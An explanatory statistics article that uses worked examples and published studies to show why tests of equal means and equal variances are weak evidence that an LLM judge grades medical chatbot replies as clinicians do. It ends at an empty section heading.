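# Validating LLM graders against clinicians with tests of equal means and equal variances

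## How an automated grader is checked against clinicians

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores another model's answers, usually against a written rubric. Developers of medical and mental-health chatbots use LLM judges to grade replies to patients, counselling conversations, summaries of clinical notes and diagnostic reasoning. Many first compare a sample of the judge's scores with clinicians' scores, which they call validation. Their methods of comparison and the conclusions they draw vary considerably between studies.

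Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies that used an LLM judge on a clinical task, with 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The time physicians need to grade answers explains most of this growth. Chatbots write free text, and the older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a poor guide to whether the medicine is right. Physicians can judge that, but they take much longer. When Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, checked a judge at the Mayo Clinic, two physicians independently read each of 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and a virtual assistant, and a third joined them for some of the disagreements. That makes at least 2,570 readings for one assistant over five months. An LLM judge can repeat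 the grading whenever the developer changes the assistant.

The validation studies also involve few clinicians. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three.

### Anatomy of a validation study

In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) ran seven models on two versions of clinical cases. One version was clean and orderly, and the other had some of the mess of a real consultation, such as irrelevant detail, lay language, strong emotion, events out of order, or a patient whose story contradicts the laboratory results. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, scored the outputs, so they needed to check whether clinicians would have scored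 them the same way.

They first chose 48 outputs from each model, a fifth of the total, for the clinicians to read. A simple random draw would have included too few bad answers from the stronger models to test the judge well, so they divided the range of performance into four bands and drew equally from each. This affects any later statistics, because a sample with extra answers from the extremes has a different average from the model's ordinary output, and usually a wider spread.

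Two senior clinicians then practised for half an hour on five borderline cases from outside the sample before independently scoring all 48 outputs per model. Half of the outputs came from tasks that required extracting clinical facts from a narrative, and half from tasks with a right or wrong answer. The clinicians and the judge applied the same rubric without knowing which model had written each output. Blinding keeps a grader's opinion of a product out of the scores, but it cannot remove a preference for a style of writing. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4 graded under the same blinding and rubric as clinicians and still gave its highest scores to an assistant built on GPT-4. The paper suggests that the model may favour text from its own architecture. However, Gemini 1.5-Pro and Llama 3.1 preferred the same assistant, so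 a general preference for machine-written prose would explain the results about as well.

In the stress-testing study, the judge had the answer key for every case, while the clinicians saw only the case and the output. Close scores therefore support using the judge when it has an answer key, but they are weaker evidence for using it to grade replies to new patients, for whom no key exists.

When the two clinicians disagreed, they discussed the case and reached a consensus. (Other studies use a majority vote or an average, and the choice matters when clinicians disagree often.) Shen and colleagues compared the judge with this consensus using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. For graded scores they used a weighted form, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa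 ranged from 0.78 to 0.86 between the judge and the consensus across models and task types, and from 0.82 to 0.91 between the two clinicians. Each figure is based on only 24 outputs, and the published table gives no margin of error. Shen and colleagues did not test whether the judge's and clinicians' scores had equal averages or equal spreads.

A study of this kind also has to test the judge on different responses from those used to develop its instructions. Collaco and colleagues tuned their prompt on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then froze it before running it on the real patients' exchanges. Tuning and testing on the same material would have made the agreement look better than it was.

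### Agreement, reliability and validity

Validation studies often use the terms agreement, reliability and validity in their conclusions, and each means something different. Agreement is how close two graders' scores are on the same response. Reliability is how much scores reflect stable differences between responses rather than measurement noise. Validity is how strongly the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores, so a grader can be valid for one purpose but not another.

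If clinicians score a batch of responses between 2 and 5, and a judge scores every response exactly one point lower, none of the judge's scores match the clinicians'. But the judge still puts the responses in the same order, so a developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better could use its scores without adjusting them. A grader that consistently scores low is called severe, and one that consistently scores high is called lenient. Li, Li and colleagues mention an automated examiner for medical students that marked leniently until its users explicitly told it to be stricter.

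Reliability can fail even when agreement is high if the responses hardly differ. Suppose ten answers all deserve a 4. The clinician gives nine of them a 4 and one a 5, and the judge does the same but gives the 5 to a different answer. They match on eight answers out of ten and are never more than a point apart. When the judge is run again, it gives the 5 to another answer. The differences between its scores are pure noise, although its average of 4.1 still supports the modest claim that the batch as a whole is good. One study in the same review reports a similar pattern, with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of only 0.59. The reviewers use it to show how far the two measures can diverge when one rating category dominates.

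Clinicians and an automated judge can agree closely on scores that have little validity. For example, they could identically apply a rubric that awards points to a chatbot for giving a crisis line's number, yet the scores would be weak evidence of whether the replies help a person in danger. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with a much richer rubric in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. On 90 simulated conversations, agreement corrected for chance was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and their consensus, but the same clinicians gave mixed ratings to the realism of the simulated users. The judge scored these conversations much as clinicians did, but this agreement doesn't show how far the results carry over to real people at risk of suicide.

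Many published papers use "reliability" for any agreement statistic between graders, so a reader who sees "the judge is reliable" has to look up which analysis the claim is based on.

### Ten responses and three judges

In this invented example, a clinician scores ten chatbot responses from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and three LLM judges score the same ten in the same order.

| Grader | Scores on responses 1 to 10 | Mean | Variance | Correlation with clinician |
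|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1.33 | – |
| Judge A | 3, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3, 3, 4, 2, 3 | 3.0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Judge B | 2, 3, 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| Judge C | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Judge A gives the same ten scores as the clinician (one 1, two 2s, four 3s and so on) but assigns them to the wrong responses. Judge B is lenient and scores five responses one point higher than the clinician does, while matching the clinician on the other five. Judge C uses a narrower part of the scale than the clinician does (range compression), giving nearly every response a 3.

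The last two patterns also occur in real data. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, found both leniency and compression in GPT-4o and Sarvam-M when they acted as judges. Their average scores were bunched near the top of the scale, while human annotators' scores were lower and more spread out.

The variance in the table measures how spread out the scores are. It is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of scores. The clinician's scores lie −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 from their mean of 3. The squares add up to 12, so the variance is 12 / 9 = 1.33. Dividing by nine instead of ten corrects for calculating the mean from the same ten scores. Judge C's squares add up to only 2, so its variance is 2 / 9 = 0.22.

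Correlation measures how closely two graders' scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For each response, the calculation multiplies the clinician's distance from the clinician's mean by the judge's distance from the judge's mean. It then adds up the ten products and divides the total by the square root of the product of the two graders' sums of squared distances. For Judge B the products add up to 10 and the sums of squares are 12 and 10.5, so the correlation is 10 / √(12 × 10.5) = 0.89. For Judge A the positive and negative products cancel, so the correlation is 0. Because the calculation uses only distances from each grader's own mean, adding a point to all of a judge's scores would not change the correlation, so correlation and agreement need to be reported separately. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) checked a panel of LLM judges against nine annotators with backgrounds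 in pharmacy, biology and biohealth. They reported a correlation of up to 0.81 and, from a separate analysis of the differences between the scores, negligible systematic bias.

All these scores are paired, because the clinician and the judge graded the same responses. If the clinician had graded ten responses and the judge ten different ones, the data would be unpaired. An analyst could still compare the means and variances, but couldn't compute correlation or agreement, because no response would have two scores. An analyst with paired data doesn't have to use the pairing, however. Shuffling each judge's scores would not change the table's columns for mean and variance.

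### From two tests to a verdict

The ten responses are a sample of the many more the chatbot will write, and another ten would have given somewhat different means and variances. Significance tests and confidence intervals are two ways to account for this variation.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise claim that the data may contradict. In a mean test, the null hypothesis is that the judge and clinicians have equal average scores across the whole population of responses from which the sample was drawn. In a variance test, it is that their scores have equal variances across that population. The test yields a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one in the sample if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the difference significant when p is below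 0.05, and otherwise do not reject it.

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the quantity being estimated. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals calculated from it would contain the true value. Collaco and colleagues used 1,285 exchanges to estimate the agreement between judge and physicians at 93.1%, with an interval from 91.7% to 94.5%. Ten scores give a much less precise estimate. The standard calculation for the clinician's mean of 3.0 gives an interval from about 2.2 to 3.8.

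Some researchers have treated a non-significant difference between graders as support for the graders. Park, Abbasian and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots*, had mental-health experts and several LLM judges score a chatbot's answers to 100 questions. They compared the experts' mean score with each judge's by a paired t-test, and called this analysis "crucial for determining the reliability and accuracy" of the automated methods. *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (2024) applies the same reasoning to two clinicians. A t-test between them gave p above 0.05, and the paper concludes that their assessments are generally consistent, although separate tests found significant differences on completeness and empathy. Outside medicine, *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) compares right-or-wrong verdicts from an LLM judge and from humans by McNemar's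 test, which checks whether both mark answers as correct equally often. The difference was non-significant in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the paper takes this as "validating LLM-as-a-Judge as a reliable proxy". It also reports high direct agreement.

These three papers test averages or proportions. A fuller version of the reasoning adds a test of variances. On this reasoning, if the means don't differ significantly, the grader is as severe as the clinicians, and if the variances don't either, it spreads its scores as widely as they do. A grader that matches the clinicians in both respects would therefore grade like a clinician, and developers could treat its scores as reliable.

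The argument is appealing because both tests come with any statistics package, need only two columns of scores, and target faults that judges really have. The mean test targets leniency like Judge B's, and the variance test targets compression like Judge C's.

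## Testing whether the average scores are equal

A mean test compares the gap between two averages with the gap that chance alone would usually produce. Most researchers use a t-test, which divides the gap by its standard error, an estimate of how much the gap would vary from one sample of responses to another. The result, t, is 0 when the averages are identical and moves away from 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. The t-test has three common versions, and a lenient judge can pass one and fail another.

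### Student's, Welch's and the paired t-test

In the formulas below, M₁ and M₂ are the judge's and the clinician's average scores, s₁² and s₂² are the variances of their scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of responses they scored. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. NIST's *T TEST*, a software manual page from the US standards institute, gives all the formulas.

Student's t-test is:

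t = (M₁ − M₂) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where s² = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here s pools the two graders' spreads, which makes sense only if their scores have equal variances in the population. The test also assumes that the scores are independent, and that either they are normally distributed (bell-shaped) or the samples are large enough for their averages to be approximately normal. Scores from 1 to 5 are never normal, but averages of several dozen usually come close.

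Welch's t-test drops the assumption of equal variances:

t = (M₁ − M₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

When both graders score the same number of responses, the two formulas give the same t. The p-values can still differ, because they also depend on the degrees of freedom, roughly the amount of independent information behind the estimate of noise. With fewer degrees of freedom, t has to be larger to reach significance. Student's test has n₁ + n₂ − 2 of them, so 18 for two sets of ten scores. Welch's test has:

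(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / ((s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1))

Welch's test again has about 18 degrees of freedom for Judge B, whose variance is close to the clinician's, and about 12 for Judge C, whose scores vary much less. The drop from 18 to 12 raises the threshold for significance only from 2.10 to 2.18, so with equal numbers of scores, choosing Student's or Welch's test rarely changes whether the result is significant.

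Both tests treat the scores as unpaired. Validation data are usually paired, which calls for the paired t-test. It starts by subtracting the clinician's score from the judge's on each response, then tests whether these differences average zero:

t = D / (S / √n)

D is the average difference, S is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of responses. The test has n − 1 degrees of freedom. It no longer requires the two graders' variances to be equal, but the differences must be independent from one response to the next, and roughly normal unless the sample is large. Independence fails if the sample includes several replies from one conversation, or if the analyst enters five rubric scores for one response as five separate pairs.

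*The bread and butter of statistical analysis “t-test”*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the paired test when the same subject is measured twice. It lists as a misuse applying the two-sample test when the same people receive two treatments one after the other. In judge validation, the "subject" is the response being graded.

### The cost of ignoring the pairing

Judge B's average score is 3.5 and the clinician's is 3.0. The unpaired standard error is √(1.33/10 + 1.17/10) = 0.5, so t = (3.5 − 3.0) / 0.5 = 1.0 and p is about 0.33, which means Judge B passes the test of equal means.

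For the paired test, the ten differences are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. They average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.53, so the standard error is 0.53 / √10 = 0.17. This gives t = 3.0 and p of about 0.015, so Judge B fails, although the scores and the half-point gap are the same in both calculations.

The results differ because some chatbot responses are much better than others, and the unpaired test counts that variation as noise. Subtracting one grader's score from the other's removes whatever variation they share. If r is the correlation between the graders, then:

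variance of the differences = s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

For Judge B, the variance of the differences is 1.33 + 1.17 − 2.22 = 0.28, a ninth of the 2.5 that the unpaired test uses. To reach t = 3.0 without pairing, the judge and the clinician would each have to score 90 responses instead of ten. The unpaired test loses the most power for the judges whose scores correlate most strongly with the clinicians' scores.

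An unpaired test on positively correlated scores rejects the null hypothesis less often than it should. This makes the test a cautious choice in a drug trial, where the researchers hope to find a difference, but it favours a developer who hopes to find no difference and treats non-rejection as a sign of reliability.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test on short scales

A t-test treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. On a clinical rubric, the first step might separate a dangerous answer from an unhelpful one, while the second might be a matter of tone. Some researchers therefore use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. A larger gap between the two totals gives a smaller p-value. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of differences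 is symmetric about zero, according to the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing.

Short scales are a problem for this test because they produce many zeros and ties. By default, SciPy discards the zeros, which leaves only five of Judge B's ten differences. All five equal +1, so they share the middle rank of 3, and the rank totals are 15 for the positive differences and 0 for the negative ones. If the null hypothesis were true, each of the five would be equally likely to be positive or negative, giving 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. Two of these are this lopsided (all positive or all negative), so p = 2/32 = 0.0625 and Judge B passes. No judge can fail this test at the 0.05 level with fewer than six non-zero differences, and a judge that usually matches the clinician may not produce that many in a small study.

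Software often replaces this exact count with an approximation based on the normal distribution. On Judge B's scores, the approximation gives a p-value of about 0.025 after a correction for ties, so Judge B fails instead of passing. When there are ties or zeros, SciPy counts every pattern for up to 13 pairs and uses the approximation for larger samples, with a warning that it may not be very accurate. A paper that reports a Wilcoxon test on a five-point scale should therefore state how many differences were zero and how the software calculated p.

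The test doesn't fully avoid the problem of unequal steps either. It still subtracts one score from the other, so a fall from 5 to 3 ranks above a fall from 2 to 1, whatever those steps mean for a patient. Its null hypothesis also isn't that the means are equal. A judge that is one point too generous on most responses and four points too harsh on a few can match the clinicians' average exactly and still fail the test in a large sample.

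### Severity is all a mean test can detect

| Judge | Average difference from clinician | Responses scored differently | Largest difference | Unpaired t-test | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 of 10 | 2 points | t = 0, p = 1 | t = 0, p = 1 | p = 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 of 10 | 1 point | t = 1.0, p = 0.33 | t = 3.0, p = 0.015 | p = 0.0625 |
| C | 0 | 6 of 10 | 1 point | t = 0, p = 1 | t = 0, p = 1 | p = 1 |

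Only Judge B ever fails, although its scores have the highest correlation with the clinician's. Judge A gets the best possible result with scores that don't correlate with the clinician's at all.

This happens because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Judge A scores three responses two points too high and three others two points too low. Judge C scores the three worst responses a point too high and the three best a point too low. The test can detect only overall severity or leniency. A larger sample wouldn't help, because if a judge's errors cancel across the whole population of responses, the null hypothesis is true. A judge could pass while overrating dangerous replies, as long as it underrated enough good ones.

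The paired t-test is also easier for erratic judges to pass. Suppose someone shuffled Judge B's ten scores so that they no longer correlated with the clinician's. The loss of correlation would raise the standard error back to 0.5, and Judge B would pass (t = 1.0, p = 0.34) even though its scores would now be worthless and still half a point too lenient on average.

Laboratory medicine has faced the same problem when replacing one method of measuring a substance, such as blood glucose, with another. Simundic, in *Statistical analysis in method comparison studies*, lists the t-test among the common mistakes in such comparisons. Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, reviewed how researchers had tested instruments for agreement and warned that inappropriate methods can mislead researchers about an instrument's validity.

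A mean test is still a good way to check whether a judge scores too harshly or too leniently on average, which a developer would want to know and could often correct. But the estimated difference is more useful than whether it is statistically significant. Judge B is lenient by 0.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.88), and a developer can decide whether a shift of that size matters.

### Park and colleagues' test of fifteen automated methods

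Park and colleagues ran their paired t-tests on scores for answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT. The model answered 100 invented questions on subjects such as panic attacks, grief and thoughts of self-harm. The experts scored each answer from 1 to 10 on five aspects of safety, and fifteen automated methods scored the same answers.

Twelve of the methods were LLM judges, made by giving GPT-4, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 three prompts each. The simplest prompt contained only the scenario, the question and the answer. The next added the scoring guidelines, and the fullest added an ideal answer as well. Two other methods used embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers, to measure how closely the chatbot's answer resembled the ideal one. The last method, which the paper calls the Agent, was an LLM that searched health websites before it scored. All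 these models are now long out of date. Newer work, such as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), tests chatbots with simulated users who have specific psychiatric vulnerabilities.

The paper gives the number of experts as five in one place and three in another, and its table of expert scores has three columns. The experts disagreed widely on some criteria. Their average scores were 7.2, 5.0 and 1.6 on whether the chatbot consistently recommended urgent professional help for life-threatening symptoms. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the experts interpreted the criteria differently and plan clearer guidelines. The automated methods still had to match the average score of experts who disagreed about how well the chatbot handled emergencies.

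The experts' overall average also varies by source. It is 6.67 in the paper's first version and 6.50 in the revised version, which added the t-tests. Park's conference abstract, *Safety Evaluation Metrics of LLM-Powered Mental Health Chatbot*, reports 7.2, the same as the first expert's average in the revised version.

The twelve LLM judges gave much higher scores than the experts, averaging between 8.10 and 9.81, and the t-test gave p-values below 10⁻¹² for all of them. The larger embedding method also differed significantly from the experts (p about 10⁻⁷). The Agent averaged 6.98, which was not significantly different from the experts' average (p = 0.1961). The results table labels the Agent's p-value "Significant" and the tiny ones "Not significant", reversing the usual meaning. The text describes the results correctly, so the labels probably record whether a method passed the test. The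 paper concludes that the Agent and the embedding methods had "the most accurate alignments with human assessments".

This conclusion rests partly on the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between a method's score and the experts' score on each answer. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel, so a low value is good evidence of agreement. The Agent had the lowest, at 0.31. But a mean absolute error can't be smaller than the gap between the two average scores, which is 6.98 − 6.50 = 0.48 in the revised paper.

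The revision explains some of the mismatch, because it changed the experts' row of the table but not the errors. However, for 14 of the 15 methods, the reported error equals the method's average minus the experts' older average of 6.67, to within about 0.01. GPT-4 with the simplest prompt, for example, averaged 9.81 and has an error of 3.14. The exception is Gemini with the simplest prompt. A true mean absolute error equals this difference only if the method never scores an answer below the experts. The Agent must have scored at least one answer below them, since its lowest score was 2 and the experts' lowest in the first version was 2.6. The error column therefore appears to contain differences between averages, which the t-test already measures. If errors were calculated this way, Judge A's would be 0, although its true mean absolute error is 1.2.

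### How far the Agent's scores may have scattered

The p-value can be used to estimate how much the Agent's scores differed from the experts' on individual answers. With 100 pairs, p = 0.196 corresponds to t of about 1.30. The shift was 0.31, so the standard error was about 0.31 / 1.30 = 0.24, and the standard deviation of the differences was about 0.24 × √100 = 2.4 points. If 0.31 were a true mean absolute error, the standard deviation could not be that large, because on a ten-point scale it would have to be below about 1.8.

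In the paper's first version, the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 1.70 and the Agent's had one of 1.66. If the two sets of scores were uncorrelated, their differences would have a standard deviation of √(1.70² + 1.66²) = 2.38, almost exactly the estimate. So if the published figures are correct, the Agent's scores had almost no correlation with the experts', like Judge A's. The same calculation for the larger embedding method gives differences with a standard deviation of about 1.1 and a correlation with the experts' scores of about 0.8.

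If these estimates are right, the t-test passed a method whose scores barely tracked the experts' and failed one whose scores tracked them closely. The Agent would also have passed only because its scores scattered so widely around the experts'. With the same shift and a correlation of 0.8, its t would have been close to 3 and it would have failed.

The estimates rely on summary figures from tables with known errors. They also assume that the t-tests used the original expert scores. That seems likely, because the revised average of 6.50 would imply a standard deviation of about 3.7 for the Agent's differences, which is possible only if the Agent ranked the answers in nearly the opposite order to the experts. No journal version or correction that would clarify this appears to have been published.

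The paper reports no correlations, but a public review on PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, finds no major issues and states that the Agent had the highest correlation with expert scores.

Park and colleagues did look beyond the averages by drawing a Bland-Altman plot, which shows the difference between two measurements for each item (Bland and Altman, *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement*). They concluded from it that every method except the Agent overrated the answers that experts had scored low, a fault that a t-test cannot distinguish from general leniency. They also noted that the Agent's differences had a slightly wider interval than the other methods', which fits a large standard deviation. However, a method whose scores had no correlation with the experts' would also have overrated many of the weak answers, so their reading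 of the plot conflicts with the estimate from the p-value. Resolving this conflict would require the Agent's and the experts' scores on each of the 100 answers.

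## Testing whether the spread of scores is equal

Judge C passed every mean test because its errors cancelled out, but a variance test can detect that its scores are compressed. Such a test compares how widely two sets of scores spread around their own averages. As with mean tests, some versions treat the scores as unpaired and others use the pairing.

### The F-test, Levene's test and the Brown-Forsythe test

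The F-test divides one variance by the other, usually the larger by the smaller. This ratio, F, is close to 1 when the variances are similar. For the clinician and Judge C, F = (12/9) / (2/9) = 6.0. With ten scores from each grader, any ratio above 4.03 is significant in a two-sided test, so Judge C fails the test (p about 0.013).

The test assumes that the two sets of scores are independent and normally distributed. *Comparing the variances of several treatments with that of a control treatment* gives an example in which the groups are independent, because it compares testosterone levels in different men. The variance was 0.0520 in ten non-smokers and 0.0075 in ten heavy smokers, a ratio of 6.9. The paper treats the data as normal because normality tests on each group gave p-values of 0.24 or higher. With only ten men per group, such tests miss many real departures from normality.

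The F-test depends on normality much more than the t-test does, because a large sample doesn't make it reliable when scores aren't normal. Suppose two graders each give a 5 to 90% of responses and a 4 to the rest. Their variances are equal, yet in large independent samples the F-test would give a significant result about 30% of the time instead of 5%. If both graders split their scores evenly between 4 and 5, it would almost never give one.

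Levene's test works better for such scores. It replaces each score with its distance from that grader's mean, then tests whether the two graders' mean distances are equal. With two graders, this is Student's t-test on the distances, although software usually reports the square of t and labels it F. The Brown-Forsythe version measures distances from the median, which makes it less sensitive to skewed scores. The clinician's and Judge C's scores both have a mean and a median of 3, so the two versions give the same result. The clinician's distances average 0.8 and Judge C's average 0.2, which gives F = 4.5 and p of about 0.048, so Judge C narrowly fails again.

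If more than half of each grader's scores are 5s, the top mark, the Brown-Forsythe test gives exactly the same p-value as an unpaired Student's t-test, so reporting both adds no information. Both medians are 5, so every score's distance from the median is 5 minus the score, and comparing average distances is the same as comparing average scores.

### Using the pairing

Pitman and Morgan devised a test of equal variances for paired scores. For each response, it calculates the sum of the two graders' scores and the difference between them, taken here as the clinician's score minus the judge's. If the judge compresses the scale, the clinician's score tends to be higher than the judge's on good responses and lower on bad ones, so the difference rises with the sum. The covariance of the sum and the difference (their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations) always equals the clinician's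 variance minus the judge's, so testing for equal variances means testing whether the sum and difference are uncorrelated.

The test statistic needs only the variance ratio F, the correlation r between the graders and the number of responses n:

t = (F − 1) × √(n − 2) / (2 × √(F × (1 − r²)))

For Judge C, F is 6 and r² is 0.667, so t = 5 × √8 / (2 × √2) = 5.0. With n − 2 = 8 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.001, compared with 0.013 from the F-test on the same scores. When two graders' scores rise and fall together, a sample with unusually varied responses raises both variances, so their ratio varies less between samples than the F-test assumes.

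Yee (1987), in *Comparative precision of laboratory methods*, shows how much accounting for the pairing can matter. Two instruments measured sodium in the same 21 blood samples, and their readings had standard deviations of 6.73 and 5.96. The variance ratio was 1.27, far below the F-test's threshold of 2.46, so the F-test found no significant difference. The Pitman-Morgan test, which accounts for the 0.984 correlation between the readings, did find one (t = 2.99, p < 0.008).

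Yee concludes that the second instrument, a flame photometer, was more precise. The smaller spread alone doesn't show this, since an instrument that compressed the scale would also produce a smaller spread. If the two instruments used the same scale and differed only in independent noise, the covariance of their readings would estimate the variance of the true sodium levels, so apart from sampling error it could not exceed either instrument's variance. In Yee's data the covariance is 39.5 and the photometer's variance is 35.6, which suggests that at least part of the difference is one of scale. The same check works for judges. Judge C's covariance with the clinician is 0.44, twice its own variance of 0.22, so its narrow spread is a sign of compression and little evidence of precision.

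The Pitman-Morgan test also assumes normality and independence between pairs. *Evidence of batch effects masking treatment effect in GAW20 methylation data*, a genetics paper, compared chemical marks on people's DNA before and after treatment, using a paired t-test for the means and the Pitman-Morgan test for the variances. It kept one person at random from each of 140 families to avoid related subjects, and it repeated the analysis with tests that don't assume normality. A judge-validation study with several replies from one conversation could similarly draw one reply per conversation to avoid related pairs.

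### One test for both means and variances

Bradley and Blackwood extended the Pitman-Morgan idea to test means and variances together, as *Comparison of two dependent within subject coefficients of variation* explains. Their test fits a straight line that predicts the difference between two scores from their sum. If the variances are equal, the line is flat, and if the means are equal as well, it lies at zero. The statistic is:

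F = ((Σd² − SSE) / 2) / (SSE / (n − 2))

Here Σd² is the sum of the squared differences, and SSE is the part of that sum left over after fitting the line. For Judge C, Σd² is 6 and SSE is 1.45, so F = 12.5 and p is about 0.003.

| Judge | Variance (clinician 1.33) | F-test | Brown-Forsythe | Pitman-Morgan | Bradley-Blackwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33 | F = 1, p = 1 | F = 0, p = 1 | t = 0, p = 1 | F = 0, p = 1 |
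| B | 1.17 | F = 1.14, p = 0.85 | F = 0.11, p = 0.74 | t = 0.42, p = 0.69 | F = 4.2, p = 0.057 |
| C | 0.22 | F = 6.0, p = 0.013 | F = 4.5, p = 0.048 | t = 5.0, p = 0.001 | F = 12.5, p = 0.003 |

The joint test keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, whereas running a mean test and a variance test separately, each at the 0.05 level, gives almost a 10% chance of at least one. However, the joint test loses some power to detect a difference in only the mean or only the variance. Judge A passes every test, but Judge B fails the paired t-test and narrowly passes the joint test, because half of the joint test checks for a difference in variance, and Judge B's variance hardly differs from the clinicians'.

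Researchers who compare measuring devices combine tests of means and variances, and they usually measure agreement as well. *Accuracy of a point-of-care CoaguChek test versus standard laboratory coagulation monitoring*, a trial of a portable blood-clotting device, used the Bradley-Blackwood test but assessed agreement with Lin's concordance coefficient, which falls when paired readings differ. It fixed in advance which values would count as poor, moderate, good or excellent. *Design and test of an automated version of the modified Jebsen test* is a closer parallel to an LLM judge, because a Microsoft Kinect camera took over a therapist's measurements in a test of hand function. That study used t-tests to check for bias, Levene's test to compare variances, and Bland-Altman limits to describe how far apart two measurements of the same performance are likely to be.

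Psychologists also use this pair of tests to check whether two versions of an exam are interchangeable, or "parallel". *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* treats equal means and equal variances as the criteria for parallelism and recommends checking them with the Bradley-Blackwood test. It then estimates reliability from the correlation between the versions. In this procedure, passing the joint test only justifies reading the correlation as a measure of reliability. Judge A and the clinician would pass as parallel, and their correlation of 0 would then imply that neither was reliable.

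### Checking an assumption before a t-test

Researchers most often test variances to decide which other test to run. Student's t-test pools the two variances, so many researchers first run Levene's test and switch to Welch's version or a rank-based test if the variances differ significantly. Similarly, *Application of Large Language Models in Stroke Rehabilitation Health Education* planned to compare experts' ratings of four LLMs with an analysis of variance, which extends Student's test to several groups, or with a rank-based test if the scores were non-normal or had unequal variances. It used separate agreement statistics, Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa, to check whether the experts rated consistently.

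A non-significant Levene's test in such a study means only that the analyst found no reason to avoid a formula that assumes equal variances. It cannot show that the ratings are reliable, because it does not compare the scores that two graders gave to the same response.

Many statisticians advise against the two-step routine even for choosing a t-test. The first step has the least power in small samples, where choosing the wrong test does the most damage. Suppose a clinician scores ten responses and a judge scores fifty others, and the clinician's scores have twice the variance of the judge's. Even if the scores are normally distributed, the F-test would detect the inequality only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, the analyst would use Student's test, which would wrongly reject equal means more than 10% of the time instead of 5%. The final p-value also isn't adjusted for using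 the same data to choose the test.

Starting with Welch's test avoids the problem and loses very little power when the variances are equal. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare, used Welch's test for all its comparisons of humans with LLMs. It had only means, standard deviations and sample sizes for the humans, which are enough for Welch's test. When scores are paired, the paired t-test does not assume equal variances.

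### Signal and noise

A grader's scores vary partly because the responses differ in quality, which is signal, and partly because of noise, such as lapses of attention or a reaction to one turn of phrase. If signal and noise are unrelated, their variances add up to the grader's total variance. Equal total variances are therefore weaker evidence for a judge than they would be if all the variation came from differences between responses.

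Take a clinician whose scores have a signal variance of 1.0 and a noise variance of 0.5, and a judge with the opposite mix, 0.5 of signal and 1.0 of noise. Both totals are 1.5, so the null hypothesis of equal variances is true, and no sample size would expose the judge. But if both graders follow the same quality and their noise is independent, the correlation between them is:

√(1.0 × 0.5) / √(1.5 × 1.5) = 0.47

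A second clinician with the same mix as the first would reach 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67.

The judge in this example responds to differences in quality only about 0.7 times (the square root of 0.5) as strongly as the clinician does, and it adds twice as much noise. The weaker response, called range compression, narrows the spread of its scores, but the extra noise widens it again, so the noise improves the judge's result on the variance test.

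Clinicians' scores can also vary for reasons that have little to do with the responses. In *Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models in Clinical Infection Control*, evaluators rated answers from three LLMs on 30 clinical scenarios. Differences between evaluators accounted for 30% to 48% of the variance, depending on the criterion, while differences between scenarios accounted for less than 3%. The remaining 51% to 69% combined noise with evaluators' reactions to particular answers. If a developer pooled these ratings and looked for an LLM judge with the same total variance, part of the variance that one judge had to match would come from some evaluators being harsher than others.

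### One clinician or the average of a panel

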